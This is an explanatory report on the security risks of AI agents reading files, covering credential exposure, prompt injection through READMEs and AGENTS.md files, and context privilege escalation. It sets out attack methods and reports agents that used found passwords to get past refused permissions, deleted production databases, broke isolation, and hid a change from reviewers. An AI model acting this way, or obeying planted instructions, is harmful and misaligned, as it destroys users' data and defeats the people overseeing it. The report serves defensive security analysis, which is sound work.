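# Information-flow and capability-security risks of file and document access for AI agents

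## How agents read files and what a read changes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass the model can call a tool, for example to read a file, run a command or send a message, and it receives the result before choosing the next step. People use agents to repair and extend software, search mail and prepare documents. Nearly all of this work involves reading files that someone else wrote.

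Operating systems separate permission to read a file from permission to change it. Reading leaves the file unchanged, but it can affect what an agent is able to do afterwards, so read permission can be less safe than it appears. A file may contain a working password, an instruction that the model will follow, or a fact that the agent can later disclose or use. Two bodies of security theory, both older than language models, are relevant here. Information-flow control tracks data after a program has read them and restricts where they may go. Capability security deals with the permissions themselves, particularly how a program gets one and what it must present to use it.

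Suppose a programmer named Ana asks an agent to repair a failing nightly deployment, the automated job that releases the latest version of her company's software. The agent can open a README written by the project's maintainers; an issue (a public bug report) from someone outside the project; a .env file, which holds a token for the live production database; and customers.csv, which only Ana and her colleague Ben may read. It can also edit code, push changes to production and post a public comment. Ana's request mentions none of these files, and she may not know which of them the agent needs for the repair.

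### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For Ana's request it would run like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few details about the machine and Ana's request.
2. The harness sends the text to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a command that prints the README.
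3. The harness runs the command, if its permission rules allow it.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its output to the end of the text, and sends the whole to the model again.

The cycle ends when the model answers without calling a tool. The text the model receives on each pass is its context. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call, is typically the language model itself (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026).

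In Bolin's own example a user wants an architecture diagram added to a README. The model calls for a command that prints the file, and the file's text then appears in the next input. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so nothing has dropped out and the new material has only joined the end. Codex sends the entire conversation again with every call. In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ the result of the tool call. Then

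$$c_{t+1} = c_t \,\Vert\, a_t \,\Vert\, o_t,$$

where $\Vert$ means joining texts end to end. If the agent reads a file at step $s$, the file's text is part of $o_s$, and so it is part of $c_t$ for every later $t$. It is an input to every choice the model makes from then on, including choices that have nothing to do with the reason for opening the file.

Anthropic similarly states in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents, that the context "does not reset between turns" within a session. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. The edit depends on both files still being in the context.

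An agent can read something without it affecting what the agent later writes. Ana's agent might read the outsider's issue at step 2 and write a patch at step 9 that the issue did not influence. The harness cannot detect whether it did, because the model processes its context as one stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, lists determining which sources a given output drew on as an open problem. For now, a cautious analyst has to assume that any source in the context may have affected the output. The rules for combining information-flow labels start from that assumption.

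The formula above breaks down when a session approaches the context's maximum size, because the harness then performs compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs, implementation details and the five files it opened most recently, and discards redundant tool outputs. Since this selection is based on usefulness for the task, a secret or a planted instruction can survive if it is useful or looks useful. Older material can also return after compaction. When a user resumes a session through Anthropic's SDK, the files that the agent had read return to the context. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, saves the chat history as a file that the agent can search for details the summary lost. Compaction is therefore not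 a reliable way to make an agent forget what it has read.

### Loading material at the start, or finding it later

A harness can fill the context before work begins with project rules, documentation and files selected for relevance using a search index. It can also start with little context and let the agent find and read material only when the work seems to need it, an approach called lazy context discovery. In *Dynamic context discovery*, Katz uses the title as the name for this approach and describes how Cursor adopted it. Anthropic uses the terms "just in time" loading and progressive disclosure.

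An agent explores files the way a programmer does at a terminal. Ana's agent might list a directory and notice a folder of deployment scripts, search all files for the text of the error message, and print only the last lines of a long log. It uses names, folder structure, file sizes and timestamps to decide where to look. In Anthropic's example, a file called test_utils.py suggests a different purpose in a folder of tests than it does among a program's core logic. After searching, Ana's agent might load a skill, which is a set of files that tells an agent how to do one kind of task and sometimes includes scripts. The skill's name and short description are in the context from the start, but its full text enters only when the agent uses it.

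Developers adopted the approach to reduce cost and improve quality. Model providers process text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and an unneeded file still uses them up. Irrelevant text also seems to make the model perform worse. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows, and reports that this affects all models, though some less severely. It attributes the effect partly to the transformer, the usual design for these models, which relates every token to every other, making $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens. Katz adds that a smaller context contains less confusing or contradictory text. Searching live files also avoids relying on an outdated index.

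Published evidence for the benefits of loading material on demand is limited. In Cursor's comparison of two versions of its product, loading tool descriptions on demand cut total token use by 46.9%. The figure covers only runs that called a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and it varied widely with the number of such services a user had installed. It is also weak evidence about source code or documents, because most tool descriptions go unused. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations. Anthropic moved some of that text into skills that load on demand but deleted other rules entirely, so the result does not isolate the effect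 of loading on demand.

Exploring files at run time is slower than fetching prepared material, and an agent can use up its context on fruitless searches. Claude Code therefore combines the two approaches. It loads a project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing notes, at the start and finds most other files by searching.

None of these accounts measures how the change affects security, but it probably both helps and hurts. An agent that reads less picks up fewer secrets and less hostile text. But nobody can list in advance the files it will need, so whoever sets its permissions is tempted to make nearly everything readable. What the agent reads also affects which files it opens next. If the outsider writes in the issue that a wrong setting in .env caused the failure, a sensible agent may well open .env to check. A stranger has then influenced which secret the agent reads, even though the issue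 contains no command and the suggestion may be honest.

### Authority, instructions and facts

Security engineers judge information by two separate properties: confidentiality, which concerns who may learn it, and integrity, which concerns who could have influenced it and therefore how far others can rely on it. The file customers.csv needs confidentiality because only Ana and Ben may see it. The outsider's issue is public, so it needs no confidentiality, but its integrity is low because anyone could have written it. The README is more trustworthy than the issue because the maintainers control what goes into it. A system can fail on one property while the other holds. An agent that posts customers.csv in a public comment violates confidentiality even though the data is accurate, and one that deploys code on a stranger's bad advice violates integrity, perhaps without leaking anything.

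A read can give an agent three kinds of thing, the first of which is authority. The token in .env works for whoever presents it, so an agent with the token in its context can reach the production database whether or not Ana meant it to. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), some test agents were refused by a database, then found an administrator's credential in its tables and used it.

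A file can also contain instructions. The README might tell contributors to run a certain check before every deployment, and Ana would want her agent to obey. An attacker's text can take the same form. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that the mechanism behind it is often necessary, since an agent cannot learn to use a tool from its documentation without letting the documentation change its behaviour. The paper distinguishes useful instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Ignoring every instruction found in a file would block many attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing a good deal of ordinary work.

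A read can also give the agent facts. Customer names in a file such as customers.csv don't grant access or contain instructions, but the agent can repeat them in a comment, a commit message or a web request. It can also act on a fact without repeating it, for example by choosing which customers' records to use in a test.

A single file can supply more than one of these. The .env file, for example, contains a token, which gives the agent authority, and the address of the production server, which is a fact.

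### Whose permissions the agent uses

What an agent can do after reading a file depends on the permissions it already has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes between authority that a user delegates to an agent and authority that an administrator issues to an identity belonging only to the agent. Industry guidance favours a dedicated identity with a narrow scope.

An agent on a laptop usually runs with the full privileges of the user who starts it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of such agents, found that they run this way and have no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the scope of terminal access as "Any command you could run", but the harness may still ask the user before it runs a command or may confine the command in a sandbox, a restricted environment.

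Ambient authority is permission that a program holds all the time and uses without specifying which grant it relies on. When Ana's agent opens customers.csv, the operating system allows it because the process belongs to Ana. It doesn't check whether the agent needs a customer list to repair a deployment. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, whose scripts often run directly on the user's machine and can read its configuration files and environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts). According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), credentials kept in those places pass to every process that a tool starts, and any other process of the same user can read them.

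Ana delegated a task, but she probably didn't mean to delegate all of this. *Agentao* (2026) presents a harness with its own permission policy, and bases its threat model on the difference between giving an agent a task and giving it unrestricted authority over every resource within reach. The same difference makes possible the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission for an action induces a program that has permission to perform it.

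Agent harnesses tend to treat reading files as harmless. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which standing rules allow most actions and a second model, instead of the user, judges the riskier ones. File reads skip this judgement because they are on a fixed list of tools that cannot modify state. Reading a file still changes the agent's context, even though it leaves the disk unchanged. The mode partly accounts for this by scanning tool output for signs of prompt injection before the agent receives it.

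### Where the harm comes from

If a secret from Ana's company appears in a public comment, or the production database loses a table, the cause could be an attacker, a mistake by the model, or the model's own pursuit of a goal.

In the threat model of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the attacker controls or influences some of the web pages, documents, repository files or tool outputs that the agent reads, but has no access to the model's internals. The outsider who filed the issue is in that position. A sentence in the issue asking coding agents to paste the contents of .env into a reply for diagnosis would be an attempt at prompt injection.

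An agent can leak private data by mistake, without any attacker involved. Ana's agent might mistake customers.csv for made-up test data and quote a few rows in the public comment to illustrate a formatting bug. Anthropic describes honest mistakes of this type, in which an agent believes a resource is only for testing when other people depend on it.

The third cause is the hardest to classify. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it understands what the user wants but goes further to get it than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. If Ana's deployment failed for lack of a database permission, her agent could likewise use the token in .env to change the database itself. Anthropic separately lists the misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, and says it does not currently see this in practice. That statement predates the summer 2026 incident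 in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off, broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that no outside attacker directed the agents and that they were pursuing their evaluation tasks. That fits overeagerness better than a private goal, but the scale of the incident makes the distinction less reassuring than it may have seemed.

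The cause matters a great deal for detecting trouble early. A filter for planted instructions won't catch the misread customer list or the borrowed token, because nobody planted anything. The cause matters less when the agent acts. Anthropic's answer to all of these causes is to block the action, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for rules that hold whatever led the agent to attempt it. The paper treats the model as untrusted, which means only that the security argument does not depend on the model behaving well. The argument does depend on the operating system, the software that checks each action, and the rules themselves. Deriving those rules from a request in ordinary language, and adapting them as the work reveals new needs, are among the problems the paper considers unsolved. For example, Ana asked for a working deployment, but her request doesn't settle whether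 the repair may touch the production database.

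## Credentials found in files

The server that runs the production database receives commands and checks the token that comes with them. It never receives Ana's request, so it cannot check whether she meant the repair to include that database. The token in her .env file is a bearer credential, meaning a password, key or token that works for whoever holds a copy. Ganesan (2026), who proposes a replacement for such credentials in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that they also work from any machine.

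### From reading a file to changing a database

Ana's agent could get from the file to the database in a few ordinary steps:

1. The agent, running as Ana, opens .env to check a setting that might explain the failed deployment.
2. The harness adds the file's text, including the token, to the context.
3. The model writes a command that contacts the database at the address given in .env and presents the token.
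4. The server checks that the token is valid and that it permits the operation. The check doesn't cover who copied the token, or from which file.
5. The server changes the data.

Permission to read one small file on a laptop has now become permission to write to a database on another machine. A formula makes the dependence explicit. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the agent's own permissions allow, $K_t$ the credentials in its context at step $t$, and $S(k)$ the actions that a service accepts from anyone who presents credential $k$. If the agent can reach those services over the network, the actions open to it at step $t$ are

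$$A_t = P \cup \bigcup_{k \in K_t} S(k).$$

Restricting the agent's own account makes $P$ smaller but doesn't change the rest of the expression. The size of $S(k)$ depends on whoever issued the credential. A read-only token adds no power to write, and an expired one adds nothing. Some services don't offer narrower credentials. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that anyone who has the connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write the whole database. The owner cannot limit the password in that string to certain tables or make it read-only.

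A harness can also keep $K_t$ empty by refusing to open files such as .env, or a separate program called a credential broker can do so by presenting the secret for the agent without showing it to the model.

In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user reports that a coding agent read a local .env file, printed the tokens of several Telegram bots in the terminal, and used them to make real requests to Telegram. The user's prompt had allowed test messages only to one designated target. This is one person's account, but nothing in it requires an unusual software fault, because each step uses a permission that coding agents commonly have.

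### An experiment with a planted password

An agent that is able to use a credential may not use it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, published in November 2026, reports some measurements of this. The researchers, who develop an open-source database tool, built an imaginary online shop in nine kinds of database, each with a production area and a staging area for tests. In a table of application settings called app_config, they planted the name and password of a superuser, an account with almost no restrictions. A simple agent then worked on short requests, such as freeing disk space or clearing out old test data. No prompt mentioned the password. The agent could run database commands, list the tables and write a final report, and it had at most 15 turns.

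The main results come from four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The agents worked under two permission setups. In the first, the agent had the account provided by the database's quick-start guide, which was usually a superuser. In the second, the least-privilege arm, it had an account that could read and edit rows but generally couldn't drop tables or change their structure. The researchers followed the vendors' security guidance for this account where it existed.

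The planted password matters only in the least-privilege arm, which covered eight of the nine databases because SQLite has no user accounts. This arm had 4,032 trials (8 databases × 14 tasks × 3 wordings per task × 4 models × 3 repetitions). Agents queried the settings table in 384 trials. A tool output contained the password in 106 trials, and in 24 the agent then used it to run at least one command successfully.

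| Model | Trials in which a tool output showed the password | Trials in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2 | 0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 106 | 24 |

Eighteen of the 24 uses came from a single task, where the user asked for a new required currency field on the production orders. The agent's account could not make that change, so the database rejected it. The agent then searched the production tables, found the password there, and made the change as superuser. Five of the other six uses also followed a refusal. Two of those six ended in permanent loss, with one agent deleting an entire MongoDB database and another deleting the backup copy of the orders.

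It is debatable whether the 18 schema changes count as misuse. The agent made a change the user had asked for. But whoever set up the restricted account had withheld permission to make it, and the agent got around the restriction with a password that nobody had given it for that purpose. Anthropic's term "overeager" fits these cases well.

The count of 24 is post hoc. The researchers registered their hypotheses and tests before collecting data, and the registered test of this behaviour covered only one task, in which the user asks the agent to remove an unused log from the staging area. The agents used the password in 0 of 288 trials of that task. This does not show whether they would have refrained from using it, because no tool output in those trials contained the password, and the agents queried the settings table in only three of them. In 127 of the trials, the agent instead guessed at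 an administrator's identity, trying names such as "admin" and "root", but the databases rejected every attempt.

After seeing these results, the researchers went back to the raw records and counted successful uses in all tasks. There is no doubt that each use happened, because a database accepted a command under the planted account. The rate is much less certain, because the count didn't test a prediction made in advance, the rate depends heavily on one task, and the trials are not independent, since repetitions of the same request tend to end the same way. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that about one in four agents that see a password will use it.

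In a separate part of the study, which involved no model, a script used the found credential to drop a table on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. Least privilege did not prevent the loss on any of them, because the script did not use the restricted account. A filter that rejected destructive commands prevented the loss on all three, but only because it recognised the word DROP. It did not detect the borrowed credential, so it would have let through a command it didn't recognise.

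The experiment provides little evidence about larger models. The researchers tested no frontier model or commercial agent, and they ran compressed versions of their models on one laptop. One model had 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time. It used the password twice, but it ran each request only once and did not attempt the schema-change task, so its rate isn't comparable with the others.

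It is also unclear whether more capable models would misuse credentials more or less often. A more capable model would probably find passwords more often and make fewer errors when using them. On three of the nine databases, none of the four main models passed half of the simple control tasks, so the study probably undercounts skilled misuse there. But a larger model might also be better trained to stop after a refusal. The figures for Qwen and Gemma suggest that models differ in this respect, but Gemma had only 34 exposures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

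### The PocketOS deletion

One incident does show a frontier model using a found credential. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In the closest first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

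The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with one request to Railway's API. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

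Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it also allowed the holder to delete production storage, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. In the notation above, $S(k)$ was far larger than he believed. An audit of which files the agent could read would have missed this, because the file's contents looked harmless to him.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) agrees on the essential point. It describes a long-lived token, valid for the whole account, that the agent found on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (a CI job is an automated task that builds or releases software). The interface accepted any valid token and ran the request, as it always had.

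PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, in an update reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway has since changed its interface so that a customer can undo a deletion within 48 hours, but this does not stop an agent from using a token it finds.

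The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked it to explain itself. In it, the agent says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and lists the rules it had broken. The reply may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model composed it afterwards in response to his question. The account of how the agent found the token in a file and used it to make the request does not depend on this reply. No attacker was involved. Crane also reports that both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unasked, but those rules were text in the context, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

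### Disclosure without use

A credential can also do harm when the agent never uses it, because reading it may send it to someone else. In the database experiment, the models ran on the researchers' own laptop, so the password was used but never left the machine. In most commercial agents, the model runs on its provider's servers, so if Ana's agent opens .env, the next model call sends the token to the provider.

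*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case of this kind observed by NordLayer, a company that sells network security to businesses. An AI coding assistant read an entire .env file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. The file held production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system, and its contents went to an outside AI service each time. Warnings did not carry over between sessions, as expected of an agent that starts each one with a fresh context. NordLayer has a commercial interest in the problem, and the assistant's reported admission adds little, for the same reason as the one at PocketOS.

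Sending a password to a model provider, which is usually a supplier under contract, is different from giving it to a thief, but it may still breach a duty of confidentiality, and it creates copies that the owner cannot find or delete. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, also from a security vendor, warns that replacing a key leaves months of prompt history in the logs of the provider and of any gateway in between. Copies of a key that no longer works are mostly harmless. The more serious risk is that nobody notices the key was read and it stays valid, as could easily happen over three weeks of repeated sessions. Replacing a key also takes care. Datta notes that creating a new connection string in Prisma Postgres does not disable the old one.

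Disclosure to an attacker is more urgent, because the attacker can use a bearer credential from a separate machine, where Ana's harness can neither block nor record its use. The agent might accidentally publish the token in a comment or commit, or a planted instruction might lead it to hand the token over. Malicious software can also take the token from the disk. In the Nx "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, which Ganesan summarises, compromised versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code ran AI command-line tools already installed on those machines to help it search for secrets. The Shai-Hulud worm stole the tokens that developers use to publish packages, then added itself to packages that its victims maintained.

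Scanning an agent's public comments for tokens could prevent an accidental leak to an attacker, but it happens too late to keep the token from the provider and doesn't stop the agent from using it on the database. Running the model locally keeps the token from the provider but doesn't solve the other two problems. Giving the token a narrow scope and a short life reduces the damage in every case.

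### How common readable secrets are

These risks matter in practice only if agents often come across working credentials. The skills that people publish for agents give one indication of whether they do. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 in a public marketplace in February 2026. The researchers searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify what remained. They found 1,708 leakage problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of the 520 malicious and attributed the rest to careless development.

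The most frequent problem was debug logging, which made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems that the researchers attributed to carelessness. Developers have a script print a key to the terminal to check that it loaded, a fairly ordinary habit when only the developer sees the output. But agent harnesses capture what a script prints and add it to the context. The user's key can then reach the model even though the agent never opened .env, so a rule against opening secret files would not have caught these cases.

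The 3.1% is a share of published skills. People install some skills far more often than others, so the figure doesn't measure a user's chance of encountering an affected one. Removing a leaked key is also difficult once people have copied the skill. Credentials that developers had deleted from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

Ganesan cites a 2026 survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub repositories during 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. Counts of leaked secrets can therefore overstate the number of working credentials.

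Agents and their harnesses can also save credentials to files. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. If the rule records the exact command, any password typed into that command is saved too. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro searched GitHub for such files and found at least one real secret in 1,122 of 104,185 public copies. When Apiiro included older versions, shared settings and saved agent transcripts, the total came to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

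Claude helped publish many of these files. It co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Two widely used secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password in the middle of a command often looks like an ordinary word.

Some secrets reach the model without the agent searching for them. Radware's *The New .env* describes live keys in CLAUDE.md and the equivalent instruction files for other agents. A developer might put a key in one of these files to stop the agent from failing on a placeholder. The key is then in the context from the start of every later session, including sessions that don't need it.

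These counts cover only files that people have made public, so they don't measure what an agent on a typical laptop can read. A file like Ana's .env normally stays out of the repository because it contains a secret, but it has to be on her machine, where her agent works, for the software to run.

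## Instructions found in files

An instruction in a README, such as the maintainers' pre-deployment check, can change an agent's next tool call because the model picks each output according to probabilities that depend on the whole context. With $M$ for the model and the earlier symbols for context and output,

$$a_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Reading a file adds text to $c_t$, which makes some tool calls more likely and others less likely. Text written by an attacker affects tool calls in the same way as text written by the maintainers.

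Older software can often keep commands and data apart. For example, a program can send a database a command and, separately, the values to use in it, and the database won't run those values as commands, whatever they contain. Language models have no separate channel for data. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers approximate one with roles. The harness divides the context into messages and gives each a role. OpenAI uses five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When an agent opens a file, the text normally arrives in the tool role.

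Providers train their models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict. This produces a tendency that no software enforces, so unfamiliar wording can defeat it. The training also helps little when instructions don't conflict. The README's check doesn't contradict Ana's request, and an attacker can write a harmful step that doesn't appear to contradict it either. Many harnesses add tags to mark for the model where a piece of material begins and ends, but Li and colleagues point out that these tags are plain text, so a file can contain imitations.

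### Ordinary documents

The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated. They added a few files to an open-source library, including a README note that recommended running a script as a routine check. When a user asked for a security review of the library, the agent read the note, treated the script as part of the review and ran it, which started the attacker's program on the user's machine.

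The attack worked on Claude Code and Codex in the modes that approve most commands without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked against GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Sometimes one of these models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. Claude Code had earlier stopped a blunt injected instruction to delete all the code in a project. The demonstration shows that a less obvious injection can succeed, but it doesn't measure how often.

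Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) summarises a test on 500 real README files. The researchers inserted a step that sent local files to an outside server, then had agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set up the projects. The agents carried out the step in about 84% of cases when it was a direct command, and less often when it was a suggestion. When the step was in a document two links away from the README, the rate was about 91%. Setting up a project mostly involves following the README, so these rates probably overstate the risk in other kinds of work.

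Fifteen people each read three of the documents and marked anything unusual, but none identified the planted step. Ana might well have approved the README too if she had reviewed it before her agent opened it. Rule-based scanners raised many false alarms because ordinary documentation is full of commands and file paths. AI-based classifiers raised fewer but missed malicious steps, particularly in linked files.

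### Files the agent should follow

Some files exist to direct the agent, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in several other harnesses. The harness usually loads them before the model chooses to read anything, and users want the agent to obey them. The agent has to judge which instructions in an ordinary document deserve attention, but the harness accepts an instruction file based on its name and location, which don't prove who wrote it.

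NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security testers built a malicious dependency (a software library that a project imports). The library created an AGENTS.md file during the project's build. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a long delay to the program and to leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of the compromised library itself. That is fair with respect to access, since the library could already run code. But the instruction file also lets the attacker influence what reviewers are told, because the agent that made the change also wrote the summary they would rely on.

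### How text gains a higher role

Li and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, made a systematic study of which material harnesses load and how much trust they give it. They describe each source of context as a triple,

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the text, $\rho_k$ is its role and $\sigma_k$ is its scope. The scope determines where the text will appear again. It can cover one session, all sessions in one project, or every project that the user opens. The paper's term "context privilege escalation" refers to attacker-controlled text moving from a source $S_j$ to a source $S_k$ with a higher role ($\rho_j < \rho_k$), a wider scope ($\sigma_j < \sigma_k$), or both. The text may change on the way as long as it keeps roughly the same meaning.

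Suppose the outsider's issue leads Ana's agent to record a "project convention" in AGENTS.md. The issue entered the context as tool output and would have disappeared when the session ended. But the convention will be loaded into every later session on the project, in a role that the model has learned to give more weight than tool output.

The study covered 12 harnesses: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The researchers used a tool built on a language model to search each harness's source code for places from which text might enter the context. Because a language model can hallucinate such findings, they tested each one by putting a random string in the proposed source, running the harness and intercepting its request to the model to see whether the string appeared and in which role. They determined each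 source's scope by running the harness twice in one project and once in another folder.

Of the 282 confirmed sources, 183 (64.9%) entered in the system role and 30 (10.6%) in the tool role. The sources included far more than instruction files. Claude Code, for example, put recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes) in the system role, and Gemini CLI loaded file and folder names in the user role. A stranger may be able to write either. Project instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md had the user role in Codex and Claude Code but the system role in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code.

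The researchers derived 1,761 possible escalation routes from the confirmed sources and tested each in two runs. In the first run, they planted an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to copy a second instruction into the higher one. For the second run, they deleted the original instruction and restarted the agent on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied instruction loaded from its new position on 1,315 routes, about three-quarters of the total. The agent also followed it on 1,034 routes, almost 59% of the total. The totals were similar with GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 loaded the instruction on 36 of its 51 routes and followed it on 31.

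The planted behaviour was harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, and a model might refuse more often if asked for something dangerous. But the test used a simple template, and the researchers expect a skilled attacker to do better. The percentages describe routes through software, so they don't estimate how many users an attacker would reach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline contain mitigations. Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a "context manifest" that lists everything a harness may load and each item's role and scope.

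A higher role may not always make an attack more effective. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that models obeyed planted text more often in the user part of the context than in the system part. They suggest that models treat user text as a direct order and give extra weight to whatever comes last. They reported the comparison only as "high" and "lower", without rates, and the two models they name, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old. Even so, the result is a reason not to rank a file's danger by its role alone. A wider scope more clearly helps an attacker, because it gives the same text more chances to work.

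### The planted file in a Downloads folder

*Markdown Is the New Executable* (Forever Security, 22 October 2026) describes a real-world case. Forever Security sells monitoring for coding agents, and its software had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

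The company says a website put the customer's file in Downloads. A web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them but let text files through, because a text file used to do nothing by itself. The researchers built such a page and reproduced the attack from start to finish. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer checked the silent download with a harmless file. These tests make the company's explanation plausible but don't prove that the customer's file arrived that way.

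Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Codex ran the planted package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

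Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers wrote a different attack for it. In about 50% of attempts, their file led the agent to change a setting so that its requests, including the user's login token, went to a server they controlled. The token is a bearer credential, so the researchers could use it to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

The vendor ran these tests itself and sells a product that addresses the problem. The two rates can't be used to rank the agents, because the attacks had different goals and used different files. The company says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, but firms that buy monitoring for agents may use agents more heavily than most firms do.

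Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a fraudulent page. It may be right that the behaviour isn't a bug, but a vendor could still make its harness refuse to load instruction files from Downloads or ask the user about any that have newly appeared. Until a harness does, Forever Security advises people not to start agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file they did not write.

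### Text that returns in later sessions

The attack on Codex changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the file from Downloads would not have undone those changes.

Zha and Wang describe the general pattern. An agent reads attacker-influenced text and writes it, or something derived from it, into a file $f$. Later the file's contents return to a model's context, and the model takes a high-risk action, such as running a command, sending a message or changing its own configuration. In their notation,

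$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H}.$$

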